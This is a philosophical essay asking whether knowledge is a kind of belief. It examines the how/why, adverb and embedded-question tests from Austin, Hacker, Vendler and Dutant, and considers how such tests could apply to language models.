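# Do language models know or merely believe? What linguistic tests can show

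## Knowledge, belief and the idea of a linguistic test

For the past century, most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have treated knowledge as belief that meets some further standard. A minority think this is a mistake, and some of them draw evidence from ordinary English, where "know" and "believe" behave differently. For example, people ask "How do you know?" but "Why do you believe?" People now say that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, know a great deal of chemistry or law. It is far from clear whether this is literally true, whether "believe" would be the better word, or whether neither word fits. No published study seems to have applied the full set of linguistic tests to language models, so anyone who wants to apply them has to draw on separate research on the two verbs and on the models.

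### Belief, knowledge and mere belief

For philosophers, to believe something is just to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as believing that it is the 21st century or that a coffee mug is on the desk. Someone can believe that the mug is on the desk without thinking about it or doubting it, although "I believe so" often signals doubt in conversation. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. One person may believe that it will rain while another hopes or doubts that it will.

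According to the same encyclopedia entry, most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism. On this view, to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right role, which includes being available for inferences and plans. Dispositionalists look instead at the pattern of what a creature does and would do, such as whether it agrees when asked, shows surprise if the thing proves false, and relies on it in action. The entry illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. The choice between the accounts rarely matters for human beings, because they have both the inner states and the behaviour, but a machine might have one without the other.

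When epistemologists compare knowledge with belief, they mean knowledge of facts, such as Susan's knowledge that Alyssa is a musician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from knowing a person or place, such as Alyssa or Vancouver, and leaves open whether knowing how to ride a bicycle is a third kind of knowledge. Knowing who, when or whether also counts as knowledge of facts. If Juan knows who won the election, he knows some fact that answers that question.

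"Know" is factive, which means that a sentence using it can be true only if what follows the verb is true. "Believe" is not factive. Williamson (2015) points out in *Knowledge and belief* that people once believed that the earth was flat, and believed that they knew it, but they did not know it because it was false. Williamson (2000) lists "perceive", "remember" and "regret" among the other factive verbs. For example, someone can regret that he sold his house only if he did sell it.

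Factivity makes knowledge depend on the world as well as on the knower. Williamson imagines a pilot who knows he is flying above the Atlantic, and then the same pilot in a perfect flight simulator, with exactly the same things going on in his head. In the simulator he believes he is above the Atlantic, but he is wrong. If that is right, examining a person's head could not by itself establish that they know where they are, and the same presumably applies to examining a computer.

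The pilot in the simulator has a mere belief, meaning a belief that does not amount to knowledge. The simplest way for a belief to fall short of knowledge is to be false, but a true belief can fall short too. In an example from Williamson, Larry believes that the name of California's capital begins with "S". His belief is true, because the capital is Sacramento, but he holds it only because he irrationally thinks that the capital is San Francisco.

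Cases like Larry's suggest that knowledge needs good grounds as well as truth, which leads to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Under this definition, someone knows that the shop is shut if and only if they believe it is shut, they are right, and their belief is justified.

Justification here means having adequate support, whether or not anyone has argued for the belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten without ever having tried to justify it.

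Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can meet the definition without being knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without realising it, has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he believes it on good evidence. But he does not know it, because his evidence was about Jones and the conclusion is true only by luck.

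Philosophers spent much of the following decades looking for a fourth condition that would exclude this kind of luck. No proposal has won general acceptance, and some epistemologists now suspect that the search started from a mistaken assumption.

### The kind claim and the entailment claim

That suspicion can take more than one form. The kind claim holds that knowledge is not a kind of belief. The entailment claim holds that whoever knows something also believes it. Someone can consistently accept both claims. Every widow has been married, yet widowhood is not a kind of marriage. Similarly, knowledge might always come with belief without being a kind of belief. But if even one person knew something without believing it, knowledge could not be a kind of belief.

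Williamson accepts that knowledge entails belief but gives up the hope of defining knowledge as belief plus something else. He observes that all crimson things are red, but nobody expects to find an ingredient, other than crimson itself, that turns red into crimson. Knowledge could imply belief in the same unanalysable way. In an earlier book, quoted in *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief* (Antognazza, 2020), he also described knowing as "the best kind of believing", so he does not seem to support the claim that knowledge and belief differ in kind.

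John Hyman does accept it. According to Antognazza's summary, he takes knowledge to be the ability to be guided by the facts, and he defines belief as a disposition to act, think and feel as one normally would if one knew. That definition seems consistent with the entailment claim. Someone who knows that the shop is shut will presumably be disposed to act as people do when they know this, and so will believe it too.

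Antognazza herself goes much further. She argues that knowing and believing exclude each other, so that nobody can know and believe the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. She uses an old model that she finds stated most clearly in Aquinas. On this model, to know is to see, in a broad sense that includes intellectual grasp, and to believe is to assent to what one does not see. More evidence for a belief would therefore never turn it into knowledge, because the believer would still not see what they assent to. The Stanford entry on the analysis of knowledge says that this is not a mainstream position.

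The best-known attack on the entailment claim does not depend on the kind claim. In a 1966 argument described in the same entry, Colin Radford imagined a man in a history quiz who gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. The man thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other answers right too, evidently because he once learned them. Radford concluded that the man knows the date but does not believe it. Williamson replies with two quiz contestants. Kerry once read a good history of China but has forgotten doing so, and when the right answers pop into her head, she regards them as guesses. Terry's story is the same except that his book was full of errors, so his answers are all wrong. Williamson argues that if Kerry unconsciously knows her answers, Terry must unconsciously believe his, since he cannot know falsehoods, and that Kerry, who is no less sincere, must then believe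 hers too. The step about Terry is the weak point, because a defender of Radford could say that Terry has only faulty memory traces and no beliefs about Chinese history. Williamson himself calls the entailment claim only "a good working hypothesis".

### How a linguistic test works

Unlike these arguments, a linguistic test relies on grammar. It begins with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "She is learning the answer" and "She is knowing the answer". A competent speaker then judges that one of them is odd, as the second plainly is. Finally, the tester uses the oddity to infer something about what the words describe. In this example, the argument is that the second sentence sounds wrong because knowing, unlike learning, does not go on over a stretch of time and cannot be half finished.

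Philosophers have built pairs for "know" and "believe" on the same plan. The how/why test uses the questions "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe?". The adverb test relies on the fact that people can believe dogmatically but cannot know dogmatically, and the embedded-question test on the fact that people can know who won but cannot believe who won.

Judging that a sentence sounds odd is usually easier than justifying an inference from its oddity to a claim about knowledge. The inference needs a further argument, because a sentence can sound wrong for reasons unrelated to the nature of knowledge, such as an accident of idiom. A sentence can also sound fine without being literally true. Allan Hazlett has argued that "know" is not factive, based on how people talk about surprises. If a team comes back from a hopeless position to win, spectators may say they "knew" it was going to lose.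 Most epistemologists accept that people talk like this but treat it as exaggeration.

There is a similar case for "believe". Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down, and says "I don't believe it". If he meant it literally, he would know something without believing it. The standard answer is that he then phones his insurance company, which would be strange if he didn't believe it. In both disputes, the two sides agree about what people say. Evidence from outside the sentence settles the matter, so far as anything does, and in Walter's case that evidence is his conduct.

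Some supporters of the kind claim prefer not to base it on words at all. Antognazza warns that her argument concerns modes of cognition, not the terms that any particular language has for them, since the same term has meant different things to different authors and in different periods. Drawing a conclusion about knowledge in general from a linguistic test in English therefore requires further argument.

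### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, or weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers turn one into a chatbot. They first split a body of text, often trillions of words long, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it further on examples of good responses to prompts, and on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. To write a reply, the finished model picks a probable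 next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The most advanced models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude from this that a model only predicts tokens, because the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system can do.

When someone says that "the model" knows something, they could be referring to at least three things. One is the network, whose weights ordinarily stay the same from one user to the next. Another is a single conversation, meaning the network together with the text so far. A third is the assistant character, the helpful speaker that a trained chat model presents to its users.

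These candidates can differ in what they know, if they know anything. Suppose a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit. The replies will get the dog's name right for the rest of that conversation, but the network's weights have not changed, and the name will be missing from a new conversation unless the product stores notes about its users. So perhaps the conversation knows the dog's name and the network does not. Or suppose the user asks for a speech by a man who thinks the earth is flat. The network produces it partly by drawing on what it has absorbed about people who deny that the earth is round. The speaker in the text says that the earth is flat, but the assistant character, who agreed to write the speech, would say that it is round if asked. A question about what "the model" believes has no single answer here until someone specifies which candidate it concerns.

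### Three ways to apply a test to a model

In linguistic tests of human knowledge and belief, English speakers judge English sentences about people, a group that includes themselves. With a language model, researchers can choose to study what people say about the model, what the model says about itself, or how the model handles "know" and "believe" when the words describe somebody else.

The results need not agree. Suppose a user says, "The chatbot knows when the Berlin Wall fell." The sentence is acceptable but becomes unacceptable if "believes" replaces "knows", just as it would if it were about a historian. The user then asks the chatbot whether it knows this, and it writes, "I don't really know things; I only generate text." Finally, she shows it the sentence "Maria believes when the Berlin Wall fell", and it replies, "That isn't good English; you need 'knows'." The user attributed knowledge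 to the chatbot, but the chatbot denied having any. Its correction concerns a sentence about Maria and has no bearing on whether the chatbot knows anything.

What people say about models is mainly evidence of how people use words like "know" and "believe". It is evidence about the models themselves only if people mean it literally. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think people do. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, everyday descriptions of a chatbot as answering a question deserve the same trust as such descriptions of a person, and answering involves having beliefs and intentions. A fictionalist replies that such talk is a convenient pretence. The grammar of the user's remark about the Berlin Wall fits either view, since someone pretending that a model knows something would use the verb in the ordinary way.

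Hacker, in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing that Someone is in Pain*, notes that a mature speaker seems to have a defeasible authority about how things are with him, so other people normally take his word unless they have reason not to. A chatbot's statements about itself have no obvious claim to the same trust. Its developers could have trained it to say "I know" as easily as "I don't really know things", without obviously changing what it knows. Even a simple report of its confidence is unreliable because chance in text generation affects the answer, as Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue in work that Millière and Buckner discuss.

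A model's use of "know" and "believe" in sentences about other people is the easiest of the three to measure, and researchers can do it without asking the model for its opinion. To study grammar, they give a model the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". They could use the same method to compare the probability of "when" after "Maria knows" and after "Maria believes". A model that passed would show that it can use the two verbs, which falls well short of showing that it has the states they describe.

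## The case that knowledge is not a kind of belief

John Cook Wilson, who taught logic at Oxford at the turn of the twentieth century, thought that most mistakes about knowledge come from trying to explain what it is. He held that knowing is a basic frame of mind that nobody can construct from belief or any other elements. In a passage quoted in Travis's *A Sense of Occasion*, he wrote that "the man who knows does not believe at all what he knows".

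That sentence goes further than the kind claim by also denying the entailment claim. Travis sets the denial aside, although he thinks there is more in its favour than first appears, and concentrates on Cook Wilson's reason for the kind claim. Cook Wilson thought that to know that the kettle is on is to take in the fact that it is on, so nobody can be in that frame of mind while the kettle is off. He therefore denied that there is a single state, thinking that the kettle is on, which counts as knowing in favourable circumstances and as something less in unfavourable ones. If there were, people who knew that the kettle was on would share their frame of mind with people who were wrong about it, and the difference would lie in facts that they had not taken in.

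On this view, no amount of evidence turns a belief into knowledge if the belief could still be false. Travis contrasts this with someone who follows the proof that 2 is the only even prime number. She sees that 2 divides every larger even number, which leaves no possibility that another one is prime. Cook Wilson wanted all knowledge to be this secure.

He also thought that people who know something can always tell, by reflecting, that they know it. This requirement rules out much of what we ordinarily count as knowledge. H. A. Prichard, who accepted it, concluded that we are not certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, and that we can know that a noise is loud but only believe that a car made it. John McDowell, whom Travis places at the other end of the same Oxford tradition, rejects the requirement but keeps the idea that knowing takes in the fact itself. So one can hold that knowledge is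 not a kind of belief without accepting Prichard's scepticism.

But so far, anyone who thinks that knowledge is belief plus something else has little reason to change their mind. Ordinary talk offers some support for separating the two. In *Mere Belief and the Etiolations of Language*, van der Schaar imagines being asked whether she believes that John is unfaithful to his wife, and answering "I do not believe it; I know it." She points out, however, that "belief" can mean a judgement or a disposition to judge, a conviction, an opinion, or unquestioned faith. Her answer contrasts knowledge with opinion, which is not what people mean by "belief" when they define knowledge as justified true belief. Another of her examples suggests that knowing does involve believing, since we rightly call someone irrational if he says he knows that dogs descend from wolves but doesn't believe it.

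### How we know and why we believe

Later philosophers looked for evidence that does not depend on contrasting "know" and "believe" in one sentence. J. L. Austin (1946), in *Other Minds*, considered how people challenge everyday remarks. Suppose Ann says that there is a goldfinch in the garden. Ben can naturally ask "How do you know?" or "Why do you believe that?" But people never seem to ask "Why do you know?" or "How do you believe?"

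Austin noticed that poor answers to the two natural questions also have different consequences. If Ann answers "How do you know?" poorly, Ben will say that she doesn't know. If she answers "Why do you believe that?" poorly, he will say that she shouldn't believe it on such weak evidence, but he won't deny that she believes it.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief predicts this difference in what is at stake, so the difference does not favour the claim that knowledge is something other than a kind of belief. If Ann's belief turns out to have poor support, it is not knowledge under that definition, but it is still a belief. The definition has more trouble explaining the question words. If knowing is believing with good support, "Why do you know?" should be a sensible way to ask what the support is.

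Hacker explains why we ask how people know something but why they believe it. People can attain or receive knowledge by various methods and means, and we use "how" to ask which was involved. Someone who wants to know whether a shop is shut can walk there, telephone or ask a neighbour, but nobody chooses a method for coming to believe that it is shut. In Hacker's view, belief, unlike faith, is not something people achieve or receive, so it has reasons but no means, and we use "why" to ask for the reasons. If knowledge were a kind of belief, reaching knowledge would involve reaching a belief, so every method of reaching knowledge would also be a method of reaching a belief.

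The answers that people give mostly fit this. When Austin imagines someone asking how he knows that there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden, his possible replies include "I was brought up in the fens", "I heard it" and "The keeper reported it", which state his training or his opportunity. People giving reasons for believing something more often list symptoms or arguments. But the line is not sharp. Austin points out that people talk of "reasons for knowing", and that a man who believes that someone was lying may defend himself by saying that he was watching him closely. English also allows "How did you come to believe that?", which people ask about cults and conspiracy theories. Hacker could reply that this question is about the history of a belief, not a means of getting one. The reply seems fair, but it shows that his inference rests on the claim that belief is not an attainment,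 which the word "how" does not establish by itself.

Austin explained the contrast differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)*, he compared "I know" with "I promise". Someone who says "I know" is giving other people her word, so that they may rely on her authority, rather than describing a state of mind. On that account, the contrast would mainly concern what speakers do when they say "I know". This is hard to extend to other people's knowledge, because we ask "How does she know?" and never "Why does she know?" even though nobody is giving their word on her behalf. Zeno Vendler (1980), in *Telling the facts*, accepted some of Austin's observations about "know" but argued that they need another explanation.

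### Believing dogmatically and knowing perfectly well

The adverb test starts from pairs such as "She dogmatically believes that the verdict was unjust" and "She dogmatically knows that the verdict was unjust". The second sounds wrong. Hacker lists many adverbs that fit "believe" but not "know", among them "passionately", "hesitantly", "foolishly", "fanatically" and "reasonably". Others fit only "know", such as "perfectly well" in "He knows perfectly well that the shop is shut". Austin had already observed in a footnote that few adverbs can fill the gap in "How ... do you know?", and that hardly any of them also fit "How ... do you believe?", which takes adverbs such as "firmly" and "sincerely".

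Hacker finds these differences striking but does not explain how they bear on whether knowledge is a kind of belief. Presumably the reasoning is that whatever can be true of an activity can also be true of its kinds. Waltzing is a kind of dancing, and since people can dance clumsily, they can waltz clumsily. If knowing were a kind of believing, people should be able to know things passionately or hesitantly.

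That principle has exceptions. People can run slowly but cannot sprint slowly, though sprinting is a kind of running. A defender of the traditional definition can say the same about "foolishly", since the justification that knowledge requires presumably rules out folly. This defence does not work for "passionately" or "hesitantly", because a true and well-supported belief can be held either way. "Reasonably" is a bigger problem for the definition. If knowledge is justified belief, it should be clearly reasonable, yet "She reasonably knows that the shop is shut" sounds as odd as the others. The argument from adverbs is therefore strongest when the adverb can describe a true and well-supported belief.

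The two groups of adverbs also seem to describe different things. Hacker argues in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that belief has no degrees. Ann can be more certain than Ben that it will rain, but she cannot believe it more than he does. To believe something firmly is to hold the belief in a way that makes it hard to shake. Adverbs such as "firmly", "dogmatically" and "foolishly" therefore describe how someone holds a belief, or how sensible they are to hold it.

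Adverbs that go with "know" tend to describe how well placed the knower is. In Austin's examples, someone may know something officially, from unimpeachable sources, or only indirectly. He attributes the "very well" in "I know very well he isn't angry" to the speaker's past experience.

The phrase "for certain" fits this pattern. Hacker, drawing on the philosopher Alan White, distinguishes feeling certain of something from its being certain. A gambler may feel certain, because of a dream, that a horse will win, but the dream does not make the win certain. He can know for certain that the horse will win only if the circumstances rule out its losing.

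Some of Hacker's pairs are weaker than others. He is right that knowledge can be thorough, exhaustive and detailed and that belief cannot, but these words describe knowledge of a subject, such as tax law, and not knowledge of a single fact, such as that a shop is shut. He is therefore comparing knowledge of a subject with belief in a single fact, which gives little evidence about whether knowing that fact is a way of believing it.

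### Knowing when the shop closes

In the embedded-question test, "Maria knows when the shop closes" is grammatical, but "Maria believes when the shop closes" is not. Hacker notes that the same holds for who, what, which, whether and how. "Know" also takes practical questions, such as what to do or whether to go, and phrases that amount to questions. For example, to know the date of a meeting is to know what the date is.

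Hacker takes this as a sign that knowledge is closely related to the ability to answer questions. We can say that Maria knows when the shop closes, and so recommend her as the person to ask, without knowing the closing time ourselves. But to report what she believes about it, we have to supply an answer, such as that it closes at six.

A defender of the traditional definition might say that Maria knows when the shop closes if, for some time of day, she has a justified true belief that it closes then. That may be right, but we would then expect "Maria believes when the shop closes" to mean that, for some time of day, she believes it closes then, and it doesn't mean that.

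If an expression can take an embedded question, that does not by itself prove it describes knowledge. People can be certain who won, but Austin grouped being certain with believing, because we ask why people are certain, not how they are certain.

Vendler drew a more ambitious conclusion from the same grammar in his book *Res Cogitans* (1972). He argued that what we know and what we believe are never the same thing, even when we use the same words for both. Munsat (2010) explains in *The Objects of Knowledge and Belief* that, for Vendler, the clause "that the shop is shut" is a different grammatical object after each verb, expressing a fact after "knows" and a proposition after "believes". Dunn and Suter (1976), in *Zeno Vendler on the Objects of Knowledge and Belief*, quote his claim that what we know is "not a ('true') picture of reality but reality itself", whereas he thought that what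 we believe is only such a picture. His view resembles Cook Wilson's idea that the knower takes in the fact, but Vendler supports his with an argument from grammar.

Embedded questions are part of that argument. The words "when the shop closes" are neither true nor false, so it is hard to see how they could express a proposition that Maria could believe. They seem instead to pick out a fact, whatever it is, and only a verb that relates people to facts should be able to take them as its object.

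In *Knowledge and Belief*, Colin McGinn argues for the same conclusion with another set of sentence pairs. "John believes that London is the capital of England" means much the same as "John believes the proposition that London is the capital of England", but "John believes the fact that London is the capital of England" is barely intelligible. The pattern is reversed with "know", since we know facts but know propositions only in the sense of being acquainted with them.

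If Vendler is right, the traditional definition of knowledge fails. Knowing that the shop is shut could not consist in believing something and meeting further conditions, because what Maria knows would not be something anyone can believe.

However, the argument depends on facts being different from true propositions, which many philosophers deny. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, uses "fact" to mean a true proposition and holds that we believe facts as well as know them. On his usage, any awkwardness in "believes the fact that" does not show that knowledge and belief have different kinds of object. Dunn and Suter object that Vendler needs the two clauses to reflect a division between the subjective and objective sides of the mind, and that he never establishes this.

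Ordinary cases of learning are a further difficulty for Vendler's view. Suppose Ann believes at noon that the shop is shut, then walks past at one o'clock and sees that it is. It seems right to say that she now knows what she only believed before. Vendler would have to treat this as loose talk, since on his view what she now knows is not the same thing as what she believed.

White and Hacker reject Vendler's account of belief for a different reason. Hacker, who refers to White for the full argument, denies that what we believe is ordinarily a proposition. He argues that what Ann believes may be just what Ben fears, for instance that war will break out, and Ben does not fear a proposition. Small children and some animals also believe things, although only language users can believe propositions. Hacker adds, in his paper on knowledge, that what someone knows is generally something a person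 could sensibly be said to believe. He therefore cannot argue that knowledge is not a kind of belief on the ground that the two have different objects.

### Knowledge as an ability

Hacker begins instead by asking why a language needs the verb "know". If a passenger asks when the next train leaves and the clerk can tell her, he only has to say "12.30". The verb becomes useful when he cannot help. "I can't tell you" might mean that the timetable is secret, whereas "I don't know" makes clear that he is unable to answer.

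Other uses develop from this one. People ask "Do you know whether the shop is open?" to find someone who can tell them, and say "I already know" to save someone the trouble of telling them. A speaker who says "I know it's raining, but I'm going out" forestalls an objection by showing that she has taken the rain into account. The verb also helps us explain, predict and excuse what people do. If Ann knows that the bridge is closed, she can take the long way round because it is closed, and if she didn't know, that may excuse her for arriving late.

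Hacker concludes that an account of the verb should start from abilities like these and not from states of mind or dispositions. This is the basis of the ability account, the view that to know a fact is to be able to do certain things with it, such as answer questions or use it as a reason to act. Hacker himself says only that knowledge has a "kinship" with ability, and he declines to add another definition to the many that philosophers have proposed. Hyman goes further and defines knowledge as an ability.

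The ability account would explain the results of all three tests. People acquire abilities by practice, instruction and other means, so it makes sense to ask how they got them. Someone can speak French perfectly well, but it makes no sense to say they are dogmatically able to speak it. If knowledge is partly an ability to answer questions, we would expect "know" to be able to take a question as its object. Because the account explains three apparently unrelated oddities, together they support it more strongly than any one of them would alone.

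However, a right answer is not enough for knowledge. Larry can correctly give the first letter of California's capital while thinking of the wrong city. Hacker remarks that guessing right is not knowing, and his account also mentions how reliable a person's answers are, given their source or the evidence for them. A defender of the ability account therefore has to say what makes an answer reliable enough, and may face some of the same difficulties that justification raised for the older definition.

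The kind claim also needs the premise that belief, unlike knowledge, does not resemble an ability. Hacker holds this, and it is easy to accept for false beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that the bridge is closed cannot act for the reason that it is closed, because it isn't. But van der Schaar describes one kind of belief as a capacity to judge. A boy who has worked out that 67 and 88 make 155 can then judge that they do whenever the question comes up. She says that knowledge can be a special case of belief in this sense. Hacker would disagree, since he argues elsewhere that belief is not a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. Whether the ability account supports the kind claim depends on who is right about belief, and the three tests do not settle that.

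### Belief as a fall-back

If knowledge is not belief that meets a further standard, we need another explanation of why the two go together so closely. Hacker says that belief is typically a "fall-back position", the description we use when a claim to knowledge fails. He compares it with trying. When Ann waves at a friend across the street, she has attracted his attention if he sees her, but has only tried to if he doesn't.

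Answers to questions work in much the same way. Suppose the clerk confidently says that the train leaves at 12.30. If it does, we would normally say that he knew. If it leaves at 12.15, we say that he believed it left at 12.30, or that he thought he knew. He may have been equally sincere and confident in both cases. Hacker argues that we should not define knowledge in terms of belief, just as we should not define action in terms of trying. On this view, the traditional definition makes belief the main ingredient of knowledge, even though we keep "he believed" for cases where he was wrong.

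Van der Schaar develops a similar thought from Williamson, who calls mere belief botched knowing. She compares it to a ship-naming ceremony that is void because the person performing it is not entitled to name the ship. Similarly, a judgement purports to be knowledge but can fail to be. A person who discovers the failure might say that she used to think she knew something but now sees that she merely believed it. We can understand this remark only if we already understand what it would have been to know.

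This argument concerns whether we need the idea of knowledge to explain belief, or the reverse. It does not show that people who know things lack beliefs about them. Van der Schaar says that a mere belief is certainly a belief, and Williamson combines the idea of botched knowing with the claim that knowing something entails believing it. Similarly, Ann may have been trying to attract her friend's attention even when she succeeded, although we would rarely say so.

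Hacker's account also makes sense of the use of "I believe" to qualify a statement. A speaker adds it when her grounds leave room for doubt, or when she got the information from someone else. Hacker gives an example in a footnote crediting Bede Rundle. A visitor might say "I believe your rose garden is beautiful" before seeing the garden, but would say "I think it is beautiful" afterwards.

### What Hacker leaves open

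Hacker is firm that knowledge "cannot be construed as a species of belief", because knowledge is related to ability and belief is not. He is much more reserved about whether knowing something entails believing it. What someone knows can generally be believed, he says, but it does not follow that the person who knows it also believes it. He calls this entailment even more contentious than the claim that everyone who does something also tries to do it. He admits that somebody might define knowledge partly in terms of belief without making it a species of belief, and he takes no side on that either. In a footnote, he observes that he knows his own name and surely does not also suppose or conjecture that it is his name, but he leaves "believe" out of that list.

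Hacker may not be able to stay neutral. In the same paper he says that knowledge is compatible with doubt, and gives the example of an examinee who has worked out the correct answer but offers it doubtfully. In *Of the Ontology of Belief* he says that anyone who believes something does not doubt it. If both remarks are right, and the examinee doubts the answer he knows, then he knows it without believing it, much like the man in Radford's history quiz. Hacker could avoid this result only by saying that the examinee's doubt is milder than the doubt belief excludes.

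## The reply that the tests reveal grammar and not the nature of knowledge

All three tests rest on judgements about two English verbs. A sceptic can agree that "She dogmatically knows that the verdict was unjust" sounds wrong and still deny that this is evidence of anything about knowledge. Dudley and Vogel (2024), in *Knowledge, the concept KNOW, and the word know*, give general grounds for this doubt. They distinguish between the word "know", the concept people use when they think of someone as knowing something, and the state of knowing. In their view, what people say is only indirect evidence of how they think, because it also depends on what they are trying to communicate.

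In one of Dudley and Vogel's examples, small children follow a story in which Danny has gone home but Andreas wrongly thinks he is still at work. An experimenter then asks whether it is right to say "Andreas thinks that Danny is at work". Four-year-olds usually accept the sentence, while three-year-olds often reject it. According to research that Dudley and Vogel discuss, the younger children may hear the sentence mainly as a way of saying that Danny is at work, which is false. If so, they were never judging what Andreas thinks, and their answers do not show whether they understand false beliefs.

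Adults who dislike "dogmatically knows" might also be reacting to something other than the nature of knowledge, but this general warning does not show that they are. To undermine a test, the sceptic must explain its result in a way that would hold even if knowledge were a kind of belief.

### Whether knowledge has degrees

Adverbs such as "perfectly well" seem to imply that people can know a fact to a greater or lesser degree. Philosophers have debated this because of contextualism, the view that the standard for counting as knowing something varies with the conversation. Contextualists compared "know" with "tall", since the height that counts as tall also varies. Jason Stanley objected in 2005 that "know" has no degrees. Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of “knows”*, disputes much of Stanley's evidence but agrees with him about the verb itself.

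Dutant distinguishes words for how much, such as "much", "a lot" and "more", from words for how good, such as "well" and "better". People can say "I regret a lot that he left" but not "I know a lot that he left". They can, however, say "Hannah knows very well that Bush is president".

Stanley thought that "very well" adds only emphasis there, like "very much" in "2 is very much an even number". Dutant replies that "very well" cannot add emphasis in this way. Nobody says "The exit is very well on the left". Similarly, people can say "He very much believes that she will come" but not "He very well believes that she will come".

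Dutant finds the same difference in French, where "bien" can mean "well" or "indeed", but "très bien" can only mean "very well". A French speaker can say "il sait bien" or "il sait très bien" that she has left, using "savoir" (to know), but with "croire" (to believe) only "il croit bien" is possible. Dutant concludes that "well" expresses a real degree when it modifies "know".

He also found comparisons in newspapers, such as a baseball reporter's remark that one pitcher "knows even better than" another that durability matters, which implies that both know it. Stanley had pointed out that people don't say "John doesn't know very well that Bush is president". Dutant accepts this and has no satisfactory explanation. But he notes that "You do not see very well that he is lying" is awkward too, and that people do ask questions such as "How well do you know that the results can generalize?"

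Dutant thinks that "know" has no degrees but "know well" does, and uses a thesis as an analogy. A thesis can be half written, but once it is written it cannot become more written. It can still be well written, which is a matter of its quality and not of how much of it exists. Dutant thinks the degrees of "know well" are degrees of evidence. For example, an astronomer knows better than most people that the solar system is big, because she knows more facts that imply it.

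If Dutant is right, "know very well" fits the traditional definition of knowledge. That definition includes justification, and "well" would describe how strong the justification is. A supporter of the kind claim could object that people also have better or worse evidence for their beliefs, so "He believes very well that she left" should make sense. The traditional reply is that having evidence is part of the meaning of "know" but not of "believe", so "well" can describe the evidence only when it is used with "know".

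German evidence weakens this reply. *Distinguishing semantic components of attitude verbs via the German modifier genau* (Wurm, 2020) studies "genau", which usually means "exactly". Germans can say "Ich weiß genau, dass es draußen regnet", roughly "I know for sure that it is raining outside", but cannot use "genau" with "glauben", to believe. Wurm rejects the idea that "genau" strengthens the evidence involved in knowing, because it also goes with the verb for remembering, which does not seem to involve evidence. Wurm also rejects the idea that it strengthens the certainty involved, because it does not go with the phrase for being certain.

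The verbs that take "genau" include those for knowing, realising, seeing and hearing. Wurm argues that a speaker who uses any of them asserts that someone knows something. A speaker who uses the verb for regretting instead takes that knowledge for granted. "Susi does not regret that she missed her chance" still implies that she knows she missed it, whereas "Susi does not realise that she missed her chance" does not.

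This is probably the best evidence from adverbs for the kind claim, since "genau" seems to depend on knowledge itself and not on evidence or certainty. But a traditionalist could accept Wurm's account, which keeps belief in the meaning of the German verb. On this account, the verb also involves a set of possibilities in which what the person knows would be false, and "genau" changes that set.

### From adverbs to kinds

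Even when two verbs do take different adverbs, concluding that one isn't a kind of the other assumes that an adverb that fits an activity also fits every kind of it. Sprinting is a kind of running, yet people can run slowly and cannot sprint slowly. An adverb can also fit the specific verb but not the general one. Remembering that a door was red is plausibly one way of knowing that it was, yet people can remember it vividly and cannot know it vividly. So the fact that "perfectly well" fits "know" but not "believe" does not show that knowing isn't a kind of believing.

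A supporter of the kind claim can answer that "sprint slowly" is a special case. Sprinting means running fast, so the phrase is close to a contradiction, but nothing in the traditional definition of knowledge similarly excludes passion.

"Argue" and "prove" are a closer comparison. A proof is an argument that establishes its conclusion. A lawyer can argue passionately and conclusively that her client is innocent, yet "She passionately proved that he was innocent" sounds odd, and "She hesitantly proved it" sounds hardly better. Adverbs that describe the spirit in which someone does something often seem out of place with a verb that reports success, even when the success consists in doing that thing. "Know" could be another such verb.

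One could reply that proving is not really a kind of arguing, because someone can prove that a bag is empty just by turning it inside out. That is fair for "prove", but the same reply for "know" requires a case in which somebody knows something without believing it, and adverbs do not provide one.

### "Why do you know so much about poisons?"

The how/why test has some apparent exceptions. A detective might ask a dinner guest "Why do you know so much about poisons?", and people often ask "How can you believe that?"

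The guest might answer that she is a pharmacist. That explains why she learned about poisons, but it isn't a reason to think any particular statement about them is true. The detective asks about a whole subject, but questions about single facts work the same way. If a stranger calls Ann by her middle name, she might ask, "Why do you know my middle name?" She wants him to explain his interest in her, not to give evidence that he has the name right.

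"How do you know that?" is a normal question, but "How do you believe that?" is not. Adding "can" removes this contrast, because "How can you know that?" and "How can you believe that?" are equally good English. The latter asks how believing it is possible, and usually implies that it shouldn't be.

Both exceptions therefore change the question. People do sometimes ask "Why do you know?", but they cannot use "Why do you know that the shop is shut?" to ask for evidence that the shop is shut, although they can use "Why do you believe that the shop is shut?" that way.

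Factivity cannot be the whole reason that "Why does Ann know that the shop is shut?" is not a request for evidence. Because "know" is factive, someone who asks this question already treats the shop as shut, and so has no need of evidence that it is. Similarly, "Why do you regret that you sold the house?" is not a request for evidence of the sale. But "know" is just as factive in "How do you know that the shop is shut?", and that question does invite evidence.

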